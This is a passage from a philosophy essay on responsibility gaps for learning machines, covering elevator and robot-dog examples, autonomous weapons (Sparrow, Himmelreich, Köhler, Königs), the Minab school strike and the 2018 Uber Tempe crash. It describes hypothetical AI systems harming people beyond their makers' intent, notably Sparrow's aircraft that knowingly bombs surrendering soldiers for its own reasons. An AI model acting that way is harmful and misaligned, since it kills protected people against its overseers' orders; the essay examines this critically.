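Matthias dismissed this kind of reply in a footnote. He points out that knowing that 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, and he infers that such facts do not help us decide who is responsible. But we do not normally require a guarantee to hold someone responsible. For example, a brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand will explode cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know which one.

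The company also has some control over how many people get stranded. Suppose 600 people call the elevator every day. Under one policy, each waits 40 seconds. Under another, 599 people wait 30 seconds and one waits half an hour, so the average is only 33 seconds. A system whose only target is a low average will tend towards the second policy. The company chose that target, and its engineers could prevent most strandings by adding a rule that sends the next free elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes. Someone can thus control a risk without controlling the particular harm, a distinction that also matters for commanders who deploy autonomous weapons.

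This reply has limits. The figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from tests or experience, and a new kind of machine has no record of failures. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. The maker might have estimated how often the robot would bump into furniture without imagining that it would learn to gallop. Failures can also be connected. If all 10,000 elevators shared what they learned, one bad lesson could strand hundreds of people in a week after years without trouble.

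Whether the maker of the robot dog has an excuse depends on how specifically she had to foresee the harm, as in the case of John and the treadmill. Anyone who sells a machine that changes its own movements around children can foresee that it may hurt somebody, even if she cannot foresee how.

### Negligence, knowing risk-taking and accident

Foreseeing ten strandings a year does not by itself make the elevator company blameworthy. That depends on what it did about them.

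Suppose the company measured only average waiting times and never checked for very long ones. It did not know that people were getting stranded, but any competent engineer would have checked. The company was negligent, and it meets the epistemic condition because it should have known.

Now suppose the company did know about the problem. The five-minute rule would have cost £20 per elevator, or £200,000 in all, and would have prevented nine out of ten strandings. That is about 180 strandings over twenty years, at roughly £1,100 for each one prevented. The company decided to save the money and did not tell its customers. It is to blame for taking this risk with other people's time and money, even though it could not predict who would suffer.

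Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for *selling* such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But a maker that decides to sell an elevator with a known and cheaply avoidable fault seems to deserve a good part of the blame for the executive's half-hour wait.

Taking a risk knowingly is not always wrong. Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would sometimes wrongly diagnose cancer in healthy people. A false diagnosis can cause great distress and expense, but it is less dangerous than a missed tumour. If the designers warned the clinics and could not reduce the errors further, they seem justified, even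 though they foresaw that some healthy patients would suffer.

Finally, suppose the elevator company had added the five-minute rule, tested it thoroughly and warned its customers, but a traffic pattern nobody had thought of still left the executive stranded. It would be hard to name anything anyone should have done differently. This looks like an accident, much like the loss of the vehicle in the sandstorm.

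Matthias's descriptions leave out most of the facts we need to tell these cases apart. If the maker was negligent or took an unjustified risk, there is somebody to blame. A gap can arise only if everyone involved acted reasonably, and then it is less obvious that anyone should bear the blame.

### Whether people meet the conditions either

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant question whether control and foresight distinguish machines from people. They draw on cognitive science to argue that people often lack both in their own actions. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that she hired the best applicant when she was responding to his accent. She did not foresee that the accent would sway her, and if we asked for her reasons, she would give the wrong ones. We may still hold her responsible, partly because this can lead her to notice and correct the habit.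 If premise 1 required full insight and control, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) likewise locates the problem in how we think about responsibility, and not in any advanced technology.

These arguments weaken the claim that learning machines created the problem, but the elevator's case still differs from the manager's. The manager did the hiring, lacked insight into it, and can learn from our complaint. When the elevator strands somebody, the machine acts and the engineers lack the insight, so the executive's complaint may not reach anyone who can learn from it. Vallor and Vierkant see a real gap in vulnerability. People who hold one another responsible are vulnerable to one another, but a machine and the organisation around it are not vulnerable in the same way to the people they affect.

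### Gaps in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they argue that every harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) adds that the idea of a responsibility gap is self-contradictory.

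They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

This argument depends heavily on defining a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. Someone who believes in gaps can choose a definition that isn't contradictory. She can say, with Himmelreich, that a gap exists when nobody is responsible but a person who had done the same thing would be. Or she can adopt the definition in *Responsibility gaps*, a survey of the debate, on which a gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we should assign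 according to strong intuitions.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object that Himmelreich's definition compares machines with the wrong people. If the elevator is a minimal agent, we should compare it with a young child, not an adult attendant. When a young child does harm and is not to blame, we do not think that something has gone wrong with morality. They call the comparison with adults the anthropomorphic mistake.

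Their explanation of why people believe in gaps is more persuasive than the charge of contradiction. People are too quick to infer that someone deserves blame because something bad has happened. They also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car properly, but we can blame him for getting into it. If you sabotage someone's car, you may be to blame if she crashes. We can also blame the engineers who left out the five-minute rule, even though they were nowhere near the 34th floor. This also answers the worry that people could use machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

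Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry about a control gap, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. The elevator controls who waits, but it treats one person waiting thirty minutes as no worse than thirty people waiting one minute each. It cannot understand why the long wait is worse, but engineers can make it behave as though it did.

How much control an agent needs depends on how much risk to other people is acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he hits no one. A sober, careful driver may hit someone because the sun is in her eyes, without having had a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some human weaknesses.

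They hold that the people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. Those people could do this by giving the machine moral agency, keeping it under meaningful human control, making it safer through engineering, or using social control.

This approach lets inspectors look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But they first need to know what level of risk is acceptable, which the definition does not specify. And if the elevator met the standard but stranded the executive anyway, the approach would establish that nobody had done wrong, but not whether anyone owed him anything.

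### One gap or several

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a faulty distribution of control.

The two can occur separately. Suppose somebody switched off the five-minute rule, but five firms had access to the software and none kept records. One person is to blame, but it is hard to find out who, and better records would help. Now suppose the records are perfect, but the only person with authority to override the elevator works in another city and cannot see the waiting times. Here control is in the wrong place and needs to move to someone who can see them.

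Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, summarises the four gaps in a table. If a city council owns the tower, they apply to the elevator as follows.

| Gap | What is missing | In the elevator case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can legitimately blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
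| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to others | The engineers cannot tell the executive why no elevator came |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The council cannot tell residents how its elevators set priorities |
| Active responsibility | A person aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Nobody has the job of checking for long waits |

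The first three gaps concern harm that has already happened, while active responsibility concerns harm that somebody could still prevent. Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the council appointed someone to check for long waits, that would close the gap in active responsibility, but the person might still be unable to explain a particular stranding. A court could order the company to compensate the executive without closing any of the four gaps.

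Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject solving the whole problem with a single technical or legal tool. They recommend designing for meaningful human control, which means aligning both machines and the organisations that use them with the relevant human reasons and abilities. This is a sensible aim, but it mainly addresses badly arranged control and cannot make anyone culpable for a harm that everyone took reasonable care to avoid.

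### Owing an answer without being at fault

Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it because of the special connection between their agency and the systems they develop. Goetze's earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (2021), distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them.

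An engineer whose elevator stranded someone by accident should not pretend to be at fault, but she can still commit to finding out what happened and follow through. Goetze also notes that if responsibility remains unclear, computing professionals may accept praise for their inventions while deflecting demands to repair the harm. A company that advertises shorter waiting times is claiming credit for what its elevators have learned, so it has little basis for denying responsibility for the half-hour wait.

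Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that such people are already responsible, whether or not they accept it. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

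Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. Unlike someone who is strictly liable in law, she may only have to explain herself, and she can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care.

Kiener applies the account to a self-driving car. Carol designs its software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, buys tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because people do not have to divide responsibility among themselves. He says the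 same of any testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed, and so finds an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. Victims cannot hold everyone answerable in practice, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for somebody to volunteer, which gives others permission to hold her answerable. The dilemma seems less serious than he suggests. It would be unfair to punish one of fifty people for something they all contributed to, but asking one of them to explain is a much smaller burden, and the executive needs only one good explanation.

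Answerability without fault is responsibility in one of the two senses Matthias himself gave, though some philosophers will object that it is not really responsibility. He wrote that when we call someone responsible, we mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment. His argument that nobody had enough control gives us a reason not to resent the engineer, but it does not show that she has nothing to explain.

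Her explanation may not satisfy the executive, though. Kiener says that answering for a harm does not require explaining in detail how it happened, and that the lorry driver may need to say little more than that he did his best and failed. An engineer could say the same without knowing why the elevator did not come. The executive would have someone to talk to, but the gap in moral accountability would remain.

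Nobody would be to blame either. Kiener replies that once people have a fair practice of answering for harm, blame is needed only if their answers reveal a fault. Anyone who still believes in a responsibility gap has to explain why blame would be needed without a fault. This is a strong challenge to premise 4, and Matthias's paper contains no clear answer to it.

### What is left of the gap

Some of these replies remove the gap, while others make it smaller or describe it differently.

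| Reply | What it rejects | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Makers can foresee and reduce risks | That no human had enough control or foresight | Shrinks it to harms that reasonable care would not have prevented |
| Vallor and Vierkant | That responsibility requires so much control and foresight | Shrinks it, but adds a gap in vulnerability |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | That blame can be fitting when nobody is to blame | Removes it |
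| Veluwenkamp | The usual concept of a gap | Renames it as two problems |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | That there is only one gap | Renames it as four problems |
| Goetze | That people who are not to blame owe nothing | Shrinks it, since someone must put things right |
| Kiener | That nobody is responsible | Removes it for answerability, but not for blame |

Renaming the gap can be useful, because a company that has lost its records needs a different remedy from one that has given nobody the authority to intervene. But a new name does not settle whether anyone is responsible when the records are complete, the right people have control and the elevator still strands somebody.

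The replies also work best when there is an identifiable maker or owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses AI agents that have no human operator. Someone may use anonymous shell companies to hide who controls such an agent. That is an epistemic gap in Veluwenkamp's sense, since there may well be a guilty person whom nobody can find. An agent may also keep running after its owner dies. We could blame her for not arranging for someone to take over, but she could no longer explain herself or switch it off.

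## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility of those who deploy them

An army normally knows which officer launched a military drone and what orders she gave, so if anyone is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, it should be her. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that even she may not be responsible once the weapon really chooses its own targets, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical.

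### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI knows what it is doing and has not misread the scene or its orders. It has reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps it wants to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

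The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepts that risk by using it. A weapon that learns will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

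The commander seems a better candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells may land off target, and we hold her responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon chooses its own targets, her orders influence its actions but don't determine them. He concludes that at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible.

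The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold an agent responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. One that did would be of little use to an army that wanted to spare its soldiers, since losing the robot would be as bad as losing a soldier.

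The appeal to punishment is the weakest step in this argument by elimination, since we also blame the dead, whom nobody can punish. The machine's lack of moral understanding is a better reason to exempt it from blame. Sparrow gives a similar reason when he compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions in battle but do not fully understand the moral significance of killing.

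Sparrow also needs the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for the occasional accident, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. An army could rule that the commander always takes the blame, but it might then punish her for something she could not control. Sparrow concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who has to answer for them.

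His comparison with child armies weakens his argument. He says that nobody is responsible for the deaths when such armies kill civilians, which is hard to accept. Most people would blame a warlord who hands rifles to ten-year-olds for the deaths as well as for what he did to the children, even though he does not control each shot.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich replies that the commander does have control, though not over every choice the weapon makes. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so one lucky hit is not enough for control.

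Suppose a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb an enemy compound at six in the morning. The drone will bomb the compound only if she gives the order, and it will do so even if the wind changes or a guard moves to another gate. She therefore controls the bombing, although she is nowhere near it.

Now suppose she orders the drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. The drone finds an enemy truck and bombs it. In a similar situation it might have bombed a different truck or found nothing.

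| Order | Outcome | Occurs whenever she gives the order? | Never occurs if she does not? | Does she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the compound | The drone bombs the compound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patrol the region | The drone bombs this truck | No | Yes | No |
| Patrol the region | The drone is on patrol and may bomb something | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Himmelreich calls the last of these a probabilistic outcome. He thinks the commander can be responsible for it, and so for the risk she took, even if she is not responsible for the bombing of this particular truck. He compares her to a killer who puts two captives in a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

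Unlike the killer, the commander may have meant well. Himmelreich therefore adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber in an attempt that everyone knows is risky. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader hoped that everyone would survive, but she still has to answer for her decision to try. Whether she is also to blame depends on factors such as the evidence she had and whether she took risks in a way that fitted her role.

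The commander has little control over a patrol, because the outcome she controls includes the possibility that the drone bombs nothing. In effect, she controls only whether the drone goes out, and she would have that much control over a completely unpredictable weapon too. How much blame she deserves must therefore depend mainly on how large the risk was, what she knew about it and what else she could have done.

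Suppose the drone wrongly attacks somebody on one patrol in 200. Over 100 patrols, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 39 per cent, and an officer who knows this cannot say that such an attack was unforeseeable. But if human crews make the same mistake on one patrol in 100, sending them instead raises the chance to about 63 per cent. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide to use force, but adds that a commander may also do wrong by refusing AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

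Himmelreich also changes Sparrow's story. His drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, an error that an army can test for. Sparrow's aircraft knows that they are surrendering and kills them anyway. A commander who sent out such an aircraft would have the same control over the risk, but she might have had no reason to expect the killings if the aircraft had never behaved this way before. Himmelreich's argument establishes that she can meet the control condition, but it does less to show that she can meet the epistemic condition, especially in Sparrow's version.

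### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, argue that control depends on whether the system responds to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. Himmelreich notes that this account places more demands on the weapon than his own definition, which places more on the commander.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. Suppose a school bus parks inside the compound at five to six, and the drone still bombs the compound on time. The commander controls the bombing in Himmelreich's sense, because the drone does exactly what she ordered. But the drone does not respond to an overwhelming reason to stop, so it is not under meaningful human control. The opposite can happen on patrol. If the drone detects soldiers with their hands up and holds its fire, it responds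 to a reason its commander would endorse, although she did not decide what would happen to those soldiers.

Himmelreich regards the accounts as complementary, and they do seem useful for different purposes, his for identifying who must answer for an attack and theirs for deciding whether a weapon is fit to use. Their requirement is much harder to meet if it demands moral competence, because a drone that reliably detects raised hands and holds its fire may show only good moral performance.

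### Partner or trained dog

An army also holds officers responsible for what their soldiers do, which suggests another way to hold a commander responsible for what a drone does. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose view Köhler sets out in detail, argues that most of today's AI systems have supervised agency. They pursue goals within certain rules, while somebody with authority over them can stop them or take over. Nyholm regards the system and its supervisor as acting together. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible, even if the child carries the gun and does most of the work. In the same way, the person who supervises a self-driving car or a military robot is responsible for what the two do together.

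Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that the human and the machine are acting together. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike two strangers walking side by side. On Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler thinks suits Nyholm's view best, each person on a shared walk must intend that the two of them go, their plans must fit together, and both must know all this. A passenger in a self-driving car may intend only to use it to get home, while the car's goal is to reach an address. The journey goes just as well without a shared intention. Köhler thinks most AI systems will not need to share intentions with people and probably will not be able to, but does not claim that no machine ever could.

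Köhler thinks an autonomous weapon is better understood as an instrument, like a trained dog. A police officer who uses an attack dog must know the risks, make sure the dog has had suitable training and keep it from harming bystanders. The trainer must warn the officer if the dog is dangerous. If either neglects these duties and the dog mauls a child, we know whom to blame, even though the dog decided to bite. Köhler sees no morally relevant difference between exposing a bystander to a 5 per cent risk of harm from a dog and to the same risk from an unreliable machine. He adds that people usually have more control over an AI system than over a dog, so they should meet stricter standards.

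This also answers Sparrow's point about unpredictability. If no one can predict how an armed robot will carry out its task, sending it into battle is reckless. The commander has less control over each killing, but she also has a stronger reason not to launch the weapon. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler would call any remaining harm an accident, not a responsibility gap.

Köhler's explanation has an advantage over Nyholm's when the drone loses contact with its base. Nobody can then stop the drone or take control of it, so it is doubtful that anyone is still supervising it. But someone who releases a dangerous dog into a crowd is responsible for the bites even if she cannot call it back.

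Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), also rejects the gap, with a dilemma. If a weapon is a genuine moral agent, it is itself responsible, and we may wrong it by making it fight our wars. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, unless the harm was a real accident. This dilemma leaves no room for Sparrow's middle region, in which an agent can decide but cannot be blamed. Dogs and young children seem to be in that region. But Köhler's argument shows that Robillard need not deny that the region exists, because a minimal agent's decisions do not cancel the responsibility of the person who put it to use.

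### Whether a gap would be bad

There may still be attacks for which nobody is to blame. The philosopher John Danaher worries about a "retribution gap", in which people want a wrongdoer to suffer but there is no appropriate person to punish. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), Danaher fears that the public would then lose trust in the rule of law, because people rely on the law to deal with their wish for retribution.

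Danaher's gap can exist even if somebody is at fault. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, points out that Danaher does not think negligence alone is enough for retributive blame. If a commander carelessly skipped a test and the drone killed a family, we could blame her for skipping the test, but people who wanted to see someone punished as a murderer would have nobody who deserved it. Königs thinks the law should not cater to this wish. It could still punish careless commanders to deter others, which might satisfy people's desire for justice.

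Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. He rejects the common fear that people will stop taking care if nobody can blame them. He argues that a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, as the elevator case also suggested. We can therefore still blame, fine and punish people for carelessness, so they have as much reason to be careful as before.

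Königs also questions Sparrow's claim about just war. The usual rules for fighting justly require armies to aim only at military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means that will work. An army can follow or break each of these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for the result. Sparrow adds that killing without responsibility shows disrespect, but Königs thinks that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect. An army could also express respect in other ways, such as building a monument to the people its weapons killed.

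Königs is right that using a more accurate weapon might show civilians more respect than using a less accurate one with a pilot to blame. But his monument is a poor answer to the relatives. Sparrow said that they were owed an explanation, and a monument does not explain why the drone attacked their house. Himmelreich's commander could tell them why she ordered the patrol and what she knew about the risk, but she might not be able to say why the drone attacked that particular house.

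Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs contradicts himself. A hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but then it is not a calamity. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, because being able to assign responsibility is good and a gap is the lack of it. Königs anticipated this objection and would answer that if the word "gap" implies that something is wrong, there are no gaps. A definition cannot settle their remaining disagreement about whether anything is wrong when a drone kills somebody and nobody was careless.

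Königs asks engineers to foresee and limit the harm their machines do. Champagne's other argument is that they cannot do this if the machines are truly autonomous. In that case, whether Disney or the Taliban had built a robot would make no difference to the murders it committed. This is implausible for any machine that learns from training, because those two builders would train it very differently. Champagne concedes that training makes an AI soldier tend to pick correct targets. Someone who can change what a weapon tends to do can make killings less likely, even if she cannot rule them out. If she had no influence over it, that would be an excellent reason not to release it, as Champagne agrees.

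Gogoshin asks what we would lose if we could not blame anyone, and identifies two main benefits of holding people responsible: it encourages them to behave well and gets them to repair the harm they have done. But blame often does both badly. Gogoshin repeats Bruce Waller's account of Toyota's early factories, where managers fired workers for mistakes, so workers hid small defects until they became large ones. Quality improved after the company began to treat reports of mistakes as useful information. Air traffic controllers also made far fewer errors after a similar change.

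Gogoshin concludes that AI does not threaten what is really valuable about responsibility, although victims may still miss the satisfaction of blaming someone. The proposed alternative is for everyone with a legitimate stake in a system to control its use in advance, by learning how often it fails and agreeing to its deployment. This could work in a hospital, but it is much harder to apply to weapons, because the people most at risk include the enemy's civilians, and no army asks for their consent. The factory comparison assumes that everyone wants the same result. Toyota's managers wanted to find defects, whereas an army may prefer not to discover that it has killed civilians. People outside the army may therefore need the power to demand answers from it, even if blame does not make its officers more careful.

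### The school in Minab

Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not remove all of these problems. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who has to act quickly on icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the decision, but he relies on the computer's judgement, which may be wrong and which he has no time to check.

The same question arises over a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Press reports, citing US officials, blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war.

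Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

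If a human did make the final decision, no minimal agent carried out this attack by itself, and the case is not a responsibility gap in Himmelreich's sense. Different people would be to blame for each of the reported causes. Anyone who received a warning about the school and ignored it would be seriously to blame. If the intelligence was old, the fault may lie with whoever failed to update it, or with an officer who should have asked how old it was. If people relied too much on AI, their superiors may have left them little choice. A thousand targets in a day is more than forty an hour, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each one, since many people may have worked at once and prepared targets in advance. An officer with the final say but no real chance to check the target would have had little control, and more of the blame would belong to those who set up the process.

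The public accounts do not show who approved the strike, what information that person saw or whether the software recommended the school as a target. On Sparrow's view, the children's families are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

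## The 2018 Tempe car crash and the law on liability for autonomous systems

The public had too few facts to say who was to blame for the Minab strike, but it had far more about a fatal car crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

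### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect objects, classify them and predict where they would go. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

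| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
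| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds, with a plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. A system calculates an object's direction by comparing the object's positions at different times. Whenever Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

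The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, unless it had consistently classified them as pedestrians and tracked their movement. Uber had good reason to expect such pedestrians. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported encountering them, and it used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them.

When the software finally detected an emergency, the car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also limited automatic braking to about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. After the delay, the system would brake up to this limit only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, although harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

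The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo so that the two systems could operate together.

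Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up a second before it. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

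### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to deal with their loss of attention, and it attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". It listed two further factors: Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

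Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had originally put two people in each car, but switched to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones and fired nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

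The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The local county referred the decision on criminal charges to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). Yavapai's chief prosecutor wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She may have thought that the company had done nothing seriously wrong, or that its failings did not amount to a crime she could prove, which was the difficulty in the *Herald* trial.

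Polk returned the case to local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told NTSB investigators she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity at the time.

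One of Vasquez's lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash a matter of time. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology and harms the operator. People blame her for a failure over which she had limited control, and pay less attention to the designers and managers who had at least as much control.

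One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

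Elish opens her paper with the Tempe crash, but Vasquez fits the description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on false information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and she was not allowed to use her phone. She had enough control to prevent the crash and should have known what was at stake, so she deserves some of the blame.

The concept is more useful for understanding the job that Uber gave her. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Uber's design relied on her to notice an emergency, but the car did not alert her until a fifth of a second before impact. She was at fault, and she bore blame that belonged to people at Uber.

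Uber also faced consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state, and the company settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). But the criminal courts punished only Vasquez.

Several people seem to have taken too little care, including Vasquez, whoever removed the second operator, and whoever decided to switch off one braking system without fully replacing it. The crash may nonetheless look like a responsibility gap, because we would severely blame a chauffeur who had watched Herzberg for more than five seconds without braking.

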